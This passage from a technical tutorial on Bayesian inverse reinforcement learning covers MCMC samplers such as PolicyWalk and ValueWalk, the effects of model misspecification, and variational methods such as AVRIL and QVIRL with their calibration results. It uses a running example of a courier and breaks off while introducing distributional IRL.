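4. If some action now beats the policy's choice in any state, run policy iteration again, starting from the old policy.
5. Move to the new reward function with probability $\min\{1,\ p(r_{\text{new}} \mid D)/p(r_{\text{old}} \mid D)\}$. Otherwise stay, and count the old one again.
6. Go back to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed because the ratio in step 5 contains the likelihood, which depends on the optimal Q-values. Changing the reward at one doorstep changes the value of every turn that might lead there, and may change which turn is best. The sampler therefore has to check or redo the planning for the whole town before it can accept or reject a small change.

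PolicyWalk reduces this computation by storing the current policy. For a fixed policy, Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so step 3 needs no search. When the optimal policy changes, it usually changes only slightly, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough. But the sampler still has to plan at every step, even when it rejects the proposal, and successive samples are nearly identical.

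How many steps does the walk need? Ramachandran and Amir prove that, under a uniform prior, the number grows only with the square of the number of states $N$. The proof requires the largest allowed reward, $R_{\max}$, to shrink in proportion to $1/N$, and the bound contains the factor $e^{2b}$ with

$$b = \frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1/N$, $b$ is 20 and the factor is about $2 \times 10^{17}$. A bound this loose doesn't tell us whether the sampler is fast or slow. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the limit on rewards is harmless because rescaling all rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But scaling them down changes the choices of a Boltzmann-rational expert unless $\beta$ rises to compensate, and a higher $\beta$ makes $b$ large again.

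Their experiments are more encouraging. They generated random decision processes with between 10 and 1,000 states and simulated two kinds of expert, one that had stopped learning shortly before its policy became optimal and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk recovered the rewards and a good policy substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither expert was exactly Boltzmann-rational, so the method worked despite at least these mild departures from the likelihood's assumption. In a 16-state problem, the sampled rewards also lay very close to the set of true rewards that had produced the same behaviour.

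### ValueWalk

Going from rewards to Q-values means solving a planning problem, but going back takes only arithmetic. Rearranging the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q-values, gives

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

In the five o'clock example, the canal path has a Q-value of 6.2, and the best action at the next point along it has a Q-value of 8. The reward for the first stretch is therefore $6.2 - 0.9 \times 8 = -1$, the value the example started with.

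Bajgar and colleagues' sampler, ValueWalk, uses this asymmetry by proposing a complete set of Q-values at each step instead of a reward function. It computes the likelihood directly from the Q-values, uses the equation above to find the matching rewards, and evaluates their probability under the prior. The accepted Q-values are a sample from the posterior over Q-values, and the matching rewards are a sample from the posterior over rewards. The sampler never has to search for an optimal policy, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest proposed Q-value.

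The change of space requires one correction. The company's prior is a density over rewards, and equal volumes of Q-value space correspond to unequal volumes of reward space. If a courier could do nothing but wait forever at one spot, her Q-value would be $R/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an interval of Q-values of length 1 would then correspond to an interval of rewards of length 0.1. In general, the prior density of a set of Q-values is

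$$p_Q(Q) = p_R(R)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar{P}),$$

where $\bar{P}$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next when the courier chooses the best action each time. Bajgar and colleagues prove that with this correction the sampled rewards follow the correct posterior in the long run. They also found that leaving the determinant out made no significant difference in practice.

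Because each step is a short calculation, the sampler can also compute the slope of the posterior density. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a widely used kind of MCMC, uses that slope to make long moves that still end at probable points. ValueWalk replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth approximation so that the slope exists everywhere.

Bajgar and colleagues compared the samplers on small grids in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid an unsafe square. They also tested PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian moves to find out how much of the gain came from those moves alone. The table shows the seconds each method needed per effective sample. The effective sample count is lower when samples resemble the ones before them.

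| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian moves | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Hamiltonian moves make PolicyWalk about 13 times faster there, and sampling Q-values gives a further 24-fold speedup. ValueWalk's advantage also grows with the size of the problem. Increasing the number of states from 9 to 144 multiplied PolicyWalk's sampling time by nearly 290 and ValueWalk's by about 4.

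The two methods also produced similar posteriors. On the smallest grid, Bajgar and colleagues used 50 recorded steps and an independent normal prior on each reward. A statistical test found no significant difference between the methods' samples for any of the nine rewards, but it treated each reward separately, so it could have missed a difference in how the rewards vary together.

Most of the sampled rewards lay near the true ones, but the reward at the goal could be positive or mildly negative. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the expert might be heading there because it is a good place or because every other place is worse. Accordingly, the goal's reward was negative in the samples only when other rewards were negative too. The reward of the unsafe square had a strongly skewed distribution. Summarising the posterior with a separate bell curve for each state would lose both this skew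 and the dependence between the rewards of different states.

### What sampling cannot reach

ValueWalk can handle continuous states, such as the position and speed of a spacecraft, if a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. In Bajgar and colleagues' tests on three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft on the moon, the apprentice policy came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations. It needed fewer demonstrations to reach that level than an earlier variational method, which fits an approximate posterior instead of sampling (see the next section).

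Each ValueWalk run took between 2 and 19 hours on one graphics processor, compared with one to five minutes for the variational method, even though ValueWalk's largest network had only two layers of 24 units. If a robot questioned an expert 30 times and recomputed the posterior from scratch after each answer, the sampling alone would take from two and a half days to more than three weeks.

ValueWalk's sampling was also inexact in these tasks. It had no model of the environment, so it estimated what follows an action from the one next state in the recording. It also left out the determinant and evaluated the prior only at selected points. More computing time would not remove these approximations. With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the denominator of the likelihood becomes an integral over all possible actions. Evenly spaced test actions can approximate this integral when the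 actions have few dimensions, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Bajgar and colleagues therefore see a role for ValueWalk as a reference for judging faster methods. They used it that way in their 2026 paper, on 100 random grids of 64 states with five short demonstrations each. The true reward lay inside the sampler's 90% intervals 88.8% of the time, so the intervals were about as wide as they should be. But the simulated experts were Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$, as the likelihood assumed, so the result shows that the sampler works when the likelihood is right, which it never exactly is for human experts.

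### When the assumed expert is wrong

Suppose Ana does dislike the grass, with a reward of $-1$, but chooses less reliably than the company thinks. Her $\beta$ is 0.5, not the assumed 2, so she takes the long way on only 62% of her trips. With the wrong $\beta$, the correct candidate predicts 88%, while indifference predicts 50% and fits better. After 100 trips, 62 of them on the long way, the posterior favours indifference over the correct candidate by more than a hundred million to one.

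When every candidate fits badly, this posterior still concentrates on the one that fits least badly as data accumulate. It doesn't widen to reflect the poor fit, and nothing else in it reveals the error. Even perfect sampling wouldn't correct the error, because it would only reproduce the same posterior more accurately.

A larger set of candidates would have helped here. With $\beta = 2$, a reward of $-0.25$ for the short way predicts exactly 62%, so the company would learn that Ana dislikes grass but would think she dislikes it a quarter as much as she does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves a general theorem that covers this case. It considers a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward function under which its assumed model predicts the expert's policy perfectly. The theorem identifies which errors in the model still leave that reward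 function with the same optimal policies as the expert's true reward function or, by a stricter standard, the same ranking of all policies.

The table gives their results for a learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert and applies what it learns in the same environment.

| How the real expert differs | Optimal policies | Ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Different $\beta$ | right | right |
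| Takes the best actions most often, but errs in another pattern | right | can be wrong |
| Sometimes takes a worse action most often | can be wrong | can be wrong |
| Different discount factor | can be wrong | can be wrong |
| Different transition probabilities | can be wrong | can be wrong |

The second row covers many kinds of expert. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the Boltzmann policy for some set of Q-values, in which the most frequent action has the highest value. If a courier takes the best road 60% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the others, the learner would correctly infer which road is best but misjudge how bad the others are.

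Other models of the expert are more fragile. A learner that assumes a maximum-causal-entropy expert can still recover the right ranking if it gets the size of the entropy bonus wrong, but any other error can make the ranking wrong. If the learner assumes a perfectly optimal expert, any error can make the ranking wrong.

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless only if the learner can rescale the whole reward function. If the company has already fixed some of the rewards, for example by entering Ana's actual bonus for punctuality, a wrong $\beta$ will distort the remaining rewards relative to the bonus.

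### Errors in the discount factor and the environment

The discount factor is more worrying, because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose an expert with $\gamma = 0.95$ is indifferent between a known reward of 6 now and an unknown reward ten steps away. The delayed reward must be worth about 10 to her, but a learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ will infer about 17.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct rewards, though in 2022 they had expected it to lead to them. They again use a distance from 0 to 1, on which reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders are 1 apart and those with unrelated rankings are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred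 reward function can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. The same holds for the transition probabilities. The theorems cover all three standard models of the expert and every environment except those in which actions don't affect what happens next.

The explanation uses potential shaping, which cancels only under the discount factor used to construct it. If shaping with $\gamma_1$ gives the kiosk a potential of $x$, then under $\gamma_2$ the value of going to the kiosk changes by $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)x$, and a large enough $x$ makes this change outweigh everything else.

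As with small changes in the transition probabilities, this takes extreme rewards, either in Ana's real reward function or in the one the learner picks. If the two discount factors are 0.91 and 0.90, a change of 10 requires $x = 1{,}000$. Skalse and Abate point out that their analysis covers the worst case, where a single bad pair of reward functions rules out a guarantee. They add that the learner will very probably be close to the truth if Ana's reward function very probably belongs to some restricted set, the learner chooses from the same set, and the set contains no bad pairs. A prior could restrict the learner to such a set, but this helps only if the prior is right about Ana.

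For transition probabilities, Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a step to the right goes straight or slides along one of the two diagonals, each with probability one third. Suppose the expert gets a reward of $-1$ for going straight and $2$ for each diagonal. Stepping right earns 1 on average, so the expert keeps doing it. A learner that assumes the floor isn't slippery will infer that the expert likes going straight, which is the only one of the three outcomes the expert dislikes.

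Another of their theorems matters less, although it sounds worse. It shows that under any continuous model of the expert, including the Boltzmann model, two almost identical policies can come from reward functions that rank policies in nearly opposite orders. At the fork, Ana takes the long way 49.5% of the time if the short-way reward is 0.01, and 50.5% of the time if it is $-0.01$. Telling the two rewards apart would take tens of thousands of trips. The distance measure ignores the size of rewards, so it treats this as a complete reversal, but a robot that confused the two would lose only 0.01 per trip. The theorem does give a reason to distrust inferred preferences that rest on tiny differences in behaviour, especially if someone later scales those preferences up.

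### Biased experts and tested remedies

Real experts also make systematic mistakes. Suppose Ana would love the short way but has never noticed it. She takes the long way every day, and after ten trips the posterior gives more than 99% probability to the candidate in which she dislikes grass. The inference goes wrong because the denominator of the likelihood includes an option she didn't know she had. Skalse and Abate note in their longer 2024 paper that Freedman and colleagues showed some errors of this kind to be catastrophic.

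The simplest solution is to treat $\beta$ as unknown too. Suppose the company allows $\beta$ to be either 0.5 or 2, with equal prior probability. After the 100 trips above, the correct combination of dislike and $\beta = 0.5$ is about 18 times as probable as indifference with either value of $\beta$. This works because the three candidate rewards fix the scale, which the data alone cannot do.

Other researchers build known human biases into the likelihood. Evans and colleagues modelled experts who discount approximately hyperbolically, and Singh and colleagues modelled experts who care about risk. Zheng and colleagues assumed an expert who acts rationally apart from occasional lapses, so a few strange choices need not distort the inferred rewards. Any of these models can replace the Boltzmann formula in a Bayesian learner. The sampler may then need a different shortcut, because ValueWalk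 requires a likelihood that can be computed directly from optimal Q-values.

Chan and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test that Skalse and Abate describe, using IRL with a range of biases taken from behavioural psychology. Assuming the wrong bias could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the assumed model came closer to the real one. This is compatible with the worst-case theorems, which leave open how often the bad cases occur. Viano and colleagues proposed an IRL algorithm designed to reduce the damage from errors in the transition probabilities without first correcting the learner's model of the environment.

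## Fitting the posterior with neural networks

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The learner chooses a family of distributions that are easy to handle, such as normal distributions, and searches for the member closest to the reward posterior. The search uses the same gradient methods that train neural networks, so it often takes minutes where sampling takes hours. But the approximation can be no better than the closest member of the family, however long the search runs.

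### The evidence lower bound

Let $q(r)$ be a candidate approximation. The usual measure of its distance from the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(r \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(r)}{p(r \mid D)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It contains the posterior, which the learner can't compute, but substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

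$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid r)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(r)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(r \mid D)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the evidence, $p(D)$, and doesn't depend on $q$. Raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) therefore lowers the distance to the posterior by the same amount. Computing the bound requires only the likelihood and the prior. Its first term is high when $q$ favours reward functions that explain the demonstrations, and its second term penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior.

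Ana's first trip through the park shows the trade-off. She took the long way, and the prior assigned equal probability to rewards of 1, 0 and $-1$ for the short way.

| Candidate $q$ | Average log-likelihood | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, unchanged | −0.98 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Certain that she dislikes grass | −0.13 | 1.10 | −1.23 |
| The exact posterior (0.08, 0.33, 0.59) | −0.47 | 0.22 | −0.69 |

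A distribution that is certain of one reward function fits her choice best, but its KL penalty for departing from the prior is too large. The exact posterior gives the highest bound, which equals the log evidence, $\log 0.5$.

With a whole town of rewards, the family will rarely contain the exact posterior. A common shortcut is to give each reward its own normal distribution and ignore how the rewards vary together. In *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, Margossian and Saul (2023) show that when the true posterior is normal, the best such approximation gets every mean right but never overestimates a variance, and underestimates at least one if the rewards are correlated. For two rewards with a correlation of 0.9, each variance falls to 19% of its true value, and an interval meant to hold the truth 90% of the time holds it only 53% of the time. They also show that when many quantities are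 all equally correlated, the divergence per quantity can be close to zero while every variance is still too small by a constant factor, so a good score on the objective doesn't guarantee accurate intervals. On posteriors that weren't normal, they found that the variances were too small on average, though not for every quantity.

Correlations like this are normal in IRL. In the small grid of the previous section, the goal's reward could be negative only if other rewards were negative too.

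### AVRIL: a distribution over rewards and one Q-function

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) used a variational bound earlier, but the baseline in later work is AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar introduced in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They had hospital records in mind. AVRIL learns from the records alone, because half-trained policies can't be tested on patients and there is no reliable model of what follows a treatment. *A Novel Variational Lower Bound for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gui and Doshi, 2023) also maximises a variational bound, but learns a single reward function instead of a posterior.

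Its first part is a reward encoder, a neural network that takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the reward there. Because one network covers all states, it can output a distribution even for states missing from the records.

The likelihood is harder. Evaluating the ELBO means drawing a reward function from the encoder, finding its Q-values, and working out how they would change if the encoder's settings changed slightly. That would put a full planning problem inside every training step, along with the slope of its solution. Chan and van der Schaar avoid it by training a second network, which holds one set of Q-values $Q$, alongside the encoder. They concede that this is "theoretically suspect", since a Q-function belongs to one reward function and not to a distribution of them. To tie the networks together, they use the Bellman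 equation. If $(s', a')$ is the next recorded state and action, the Q-network implies a reward of $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$, and the encoder should find that reward plausible. Both networks maximise

$$\sum_{D}\left[\log \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R(s,a)) \,\|\, p(R(s,a))\big) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)\right].$$

The first term alone would be behavioural cloning, which copies actions without modelling reward. The second keeps the reward distribution near the prior. The third is the link, and the user has to choose its weight $\lambda$. This link is often called a "soft" constraint, meaning that violations are penalised. The Q-values are ordinary Q-values, not the soft Q-values of a maximum-causal-entropy expert.

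AVRIL can infer rewards from data that no earlier Bayesian method could handle. On intensive care records, it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics with the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods tested. The inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. AVRIL also reached expert level on three simulated control tasks, though not always as quickly as dedicated imitation methods. Predicting actions tests the Q-network but provides little evidence about whether the variances are right, and hospital records contain no true reward to check them against.

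### Why AVRIL's uncertainty is too small

In the true posterior, much of the spread in rewards comes from spread in the Q-values, since each plausible set of Q-values implies different rewards. A single Q-function implies only one reward for each recorded step, and the third term of the objective pushes the encoder to concentrate on that reward.

A short calculation shows how much the result depends on $\lambda$. Take a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the implied reward is 0. The parts of the objective that depend on the encoder's variance $v$ are then

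$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)\log v - \tfrac{1}{2}v,$$

which is largest at $v = 1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the variance is 0.5, and with $\lambda = 0.9$ it is 0.1. Above 1, the objective grows without limit as the variance shrinks to zero, whatever the implied reward. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the answer. Ten more trips by Ana add ten more copies of the same terms, so the width reflects the user's choice of $\lambda$ and not how much she has revealed.

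Bajgar and colleagues saw this sensitivity in a three-by-three grid where their reference sampler, ValueWalk, estimated reward standard deviations between 40 and 64. With $\lambda = 0.2$, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 brought it below 0.001 in eight states, and lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

Chan and van der Schaar show a grid in which the reward's standard deviation is high wherever the expert seldom went. Such a map can distinguish visited places from unvisited ones even if all its standard deviations are wrong. In their earlier comparison, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL made the true rewards of both the goal and an obstacle extremely improbable. As originally designed, AVRIL also left its estimate of the obstacle's reward unchanged, because the expert had never stepped there. A sampler given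 the layout can learn from the expert's detour around the obstacle, and so could a version of AVRIL that they gave the same information.

AVRIL's posterior can also be too wide. In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mandyam, Li and colleagues tested AVRIL on a grid of four states. In one state, where the true reward was 0, its posterior was nearly flat, while samples from the standard Bayesian method were close to 0. One possible cause is that $\lambda$ was too small.

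AVRIL's objective was later reused in work on language models, including *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024).

### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL) fits a distribution over Q-values and, like ValueWalk, derives the rewards from them. Bajgar and colleagues presented it at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026.

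For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the optimal Q-value, along with an embedding (a short list of numbers). Pairs with nearby embeddings have highly correlated Q-values. These outputs define a joint normal distribution over the Q-values of any set of state-action pairs.

The correlations matter because demonstrations show the differences between Q-values but not their overall level. Suppose the robot's estimates at five o'clock are 6.2 for the canal path and 5.3 for the main road, each with a standard deviation of 3. If their correlation is 0.99, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.4, so the robot can be confident about which route Ana prefers even though it knows little about how good either one is. If it treated the estimates as independent, the standard deviation of the gap would be 4.2.

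To get a reward, QVIRL subtracts the discounted expected value of the next state from the Q-value. The value of a state is the maximum of its Q-values, and this causes a difficulty. A difference of jointly normal variables is normal, but a maximum isn't. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the mean and variance of the larger of two jointly normal variables, and approximations for more than two. If the two have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and their difference has standard deviation $\omega$, the mean of the larger one is

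$$\mu_1 \Phi(\nu) + \mu_2 \Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\varphi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\omega},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. With more actions, QVIRL takes the maximum of the first two, treats it as normal, compares it with the third, and so on.

Suppose two streets lead on from a junction, and the robot estimates the value of each as 8, with independent errors of standard deviation 1. Ana will take whichever street is better, so the expected value of continuing from the junction is 8.56. A simpler option is to use the distribution of the action with the highest mean, which here would give 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot would then overestimate the reward for reaching the junction by about 0.5. Bajgar and colleagues found that this shortcut still works well in most cases, and recommend starting with it when reimplementing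 the method.

Correlations also determine how precise the rewards are. If the Q-value of an action and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 3, and their correlation is 0.99, the reward computed from them has a standard deviation of 0.5. Without the correlation, it would be 4.

### The likelihood and the loss

The probability of a recorded action now has to be averaged over all the Q-values that the robot considers possible. This average has no exact formula. QVIRL adapts an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, who developed it to measure the uncertainty of image classifiers and similar networks:

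$$p(a \mid s) \approx \left(\sum_{a'} \exp\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a - \mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1 + 3\pi^{-2}\beta^2 \omega_{aa'}^2}}\right)\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the mean Q-value of action $a$, and $\omega_{aa'}$ is the standard deviation of the gap between two actions' Q-values. Uncertainty about a gap reduces its effect on the action probabilities. In the five o'clock example, with $\beta = 1$, the approximate probability of the canal path is 71% when the two Q-values have a correlation of 0.99 and 59% when they are independent. The formula is exact when there is no uncertainty. With more than two actions, the approximate probabilities may not sum to one, so Lu and colleagues rescale them, but QVIRL's published formula omits this step. Bajgar and colleagues compared the approximation with averages over 10,000 random draws for two actions and found it reasonably good, but worse at low correlations.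 Training with random draws instead of the approximation made QVIRL unstable.

The loss that QVIRL minimises is

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log p(a \mid s) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R) \,\|\, p(R)\big),$$

where $q(R)$ is the normal distribution over rewards that follows from the Q-values. No weight $\lambda$ links rewards to Q-values, because the Bellman equation already does so.

Bajgar and colleagues call this loss "similar" to the ELBO. Apart from the reversed sign, the difference is that the ELBO averages the logarithm of the likelihood over reward functions, whereas this loss takes the logarithm of the average likelihood, separately for each decision. After Ana's first trip through the park, minimising the loss over the three candidates would give probabilities of 0.16, 0.30 and 0.54, somewhat closer to the prior than the exact posterior probabilities of 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59.

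The gap can become much larger when the same decision recurs. Suppose Ana takes the long way on 500 of 1,000 trips. The exact posterior then puts almost all its probability close to indifference to grass. But the prior already gives a 50% chance of the long way, and keeping it incurs no penalty, so it minimises the loss however many trips she makes. Averaging separately for each decision amounts to assuming that Ana draws a new reward function for each trip. Her choices are then explained by changing tastes, and data that should resolve the robot's uncertainty no longer do so. Whether this matters in practice depends on how often similar decisions recur, and small test problems with few demonstrations would hardly reveal it.

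### Are the intervals honest?

A posterior is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018) explains that exact posteriors have this property on average if the true value is drawn from the prior and the data come from the assumed likelihood. An approximate posterior may not be calibrated, and simulation can measure how far its coverage is from 90%.

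Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL and AVRIL in this way on the same 100 random grids they used to check ValueWalk's intervals. The simulated expert behaved according to the assumed likelihood, and the true rewards were drawn from the normal distribution that the learners used as a prior. The reference was 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid. The tested version of AVRIL had two advantages over the original. It used knowledge of the environment, and its $\lambda$ was chosen to bring its posterior as close as possible to the reference on ten other grids.

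| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

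The Wasserstein distance between two reward distributions is the average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The total variation distance between two distributions over actions is the share of probability that must move from some actions to others to make them match.

AVRIL is overconfident. The true rewards fall outside its 90% intervals almost half the time instead of 10% of the time, and its posterior density at the true reward is typically about 170 times lower than QVIRL's.

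The evidence for QVIRL is good but less decisive than it looks from the first row. Since the true rewards came from the prior, a learner that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have had 90% coverage. If the prior's standard deviation was 3, as the scores suggest, its average log density would have been about −2.52, not far below ValueWalk's −2.43. The expert visited at most 25 of the 64 states, so the demonstrations provided little information about most rewards. The distances are more informative. QVIRL's reward posterior was much closer to the reference than AVRIL's, but its predicted policy differed from ValueWalk's by about a fifth of the probability, only slightly less than AVRIL's did.

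### Policies from the approximate posterior

Errors in a posterior matter most if they lead to bad decisions. Bajgar and colleagues used each method to derive two policies for every grid. One maximised the average return over the posterior, and the other maximised the CVaR over the worst 10% of reward functions. Scores in the table are scaled so that 0 is the return of random behaviour and 100 is the return of the best policy under the true reward. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior for every method.

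| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

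QVIRL does almost as well as sampling on average return, but its cautious policy is less convincing. That policy gives up 17 points of average return and gains 0.7 points in the worst cases, less than the standard error of either figure. ValueWalk's cautious policy does better on both average and worst-case returns. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less faithfully than its mean. A cautious robot relies on those tails, so a courier company worried about misreading Ana would have reason to prefer sampling wherever the problem was small enough.

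In the last row, the best policy for the true reward does terribly in the worst cases. It is optimized for the true reward, so it passes through states that the expert never visited. Based on the demonstrations alone, those states might be harmful.

Caution worked in a smaller example, where Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL a grid with only one square whose reward was unknown and one demonstration that went around that square. From a neighbouring square, cutting through the unknown one had a Q-value of 8.0 under the mean reward, compared with 5.2 for going around. When they lowered each reward by two standard deviations, the Q-value of cutting through fell to 2.7, and the apprentice policy went around.

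### From grids to Atari

QVIRL trains in 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, except on Atari games. In two larger simulations, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway, it needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods to produce policies close to the expert's, and its policies varied less between runs. With 15 demonstrations of landing or three of driving, the other methods all caught up.

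On Atari games, QVIRL learned directly from screen images, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done. Each method received 20 demonstrations, and QVIRL's strongest competitor was *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), which learns one soft Q-function. The policy and a single reward function both follow from that Q-function, so IQ-Learn, like QVIRL, avoids planning, but it does not estimate uncertainty.

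| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | 658 ± 34 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 |

So inferring a posterior reduced performance little, if at all. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

It is still unclear how good that posterior is, because no sampler can supply a reference for a game played from pixels. Bajgar and colleagues instead report the log-likelihood of held-out expert actions. QVIRL scored −2.09 on Pong and −5.19 on Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn scored −12.43 and −8.99. QVIRL has an advantage on this measure because averaging over uncertain Q-values avoids extreme predictions. If the figures are averages per action, uniform guessing among the six actions that each game normally has would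 score −1.79, better than any of the methods. A policy can evidently play well without predicting the expert's individual moves, perhaps because several actions are often about equally good in these games.

QVIRL's posterior can also help the learner choose which demonstrations to ask for next, a use that AVRIL's supports poorly.

### Remaining limits

QVIRL's posterior over rewards is normal, while true posteriors are often skewed. In the three-by-three grid, QVIRL roughly matched the sampler's means and variances but missed the long tails towards negative rewards in many states. Missing these tails may partly explain why its cautious policies are weak. A normal distribution also can't represent several separate explanations of the same behaviour, each with its own peak. Bajgar and colleagues suggest transforming the normal distribution to allow for skew, but all the results above use the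 untransformed version.

Continuous actions are a problem for QVIRL, as they are for ValueWalk, because both the likelihood and Clark's procedure go through the possible actions one by one.

A more practical limit is that QVIRL learns about rewards only at the states and actions it trains on, while uncertainty matters most where the expert hasn't been. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding recordings from elsewhere, such as trial runs of the apprentice policy. These recordings needn't show good behaviour, since the Bellman equation holds for any action, but they must be safe to collect, which rules out most options for hospital patients.

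In large environments, QVIRL also computes the prior term on small batches of data, which upsets the balance between prior and likelihood that Bayes' rule would set. Bajgar and colleagues restore the balance with an adjustable weight. Unlike AVRIL's $\lambda$, this weight doesn't tie the rewards to a single Q-function, but it still affects how far the posterior moves from the prior. They checked calibration only on the grids, where the weight isn't needed.

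The user has to supply $\beta$. Bajgar and colleagues trained QVIRL with correct and incorrect values of $\beta$ on simulated experts that ranged from random to optimal. Setting $\beta$ slightly too low, which treats the expert as less reliable than it is, did less harm than setting it too high. With very few demonstrations, underestimating $\beta$ gave the best predictions, probably because it kept the learner from drawing overly strong conclusions from a few choices.

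## Learning rewards that are themselves random

The methods in the last two sections treat Ana's reward function as fixed but unknown, but her tips can be random. One customer always gives her two euros, and another gives nothing or four euros with equal probability. Distributional inverse reinforcement learning (DistIRL), which Wu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, tries to infer the whole distribution of such rewards from demonstrations alone.

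It starts from maximum-entropy IRL, which we can write as a game between a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$:

$$\max_\pi \min_r\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_E[r] + H(\pi) + \psi(r).$$

The first two terms are the average rewards of the learner and the expert, $H$ is the entropy bonus, and $\psi$ penalises implausible rewards. The reward step adjusts the reward to favour the expert over the learner, and the policy step then improves the learner. Because both steps use only averages, the game can't determine how much a reward varies or whether it is skewed (has one tail longer than the other). For example, the two customers' tips both average two euros, so exchanging one for the other changes nothing in the game.

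### First-order stochastic dominance

DistIRL compares whole distributions of returns instead. Let $F_X(z)$ be the probability that $X$ is at most $z$. Then $X$ first-order stochastically dominates $Y$ if

$$F_X(z) \le F_Y(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

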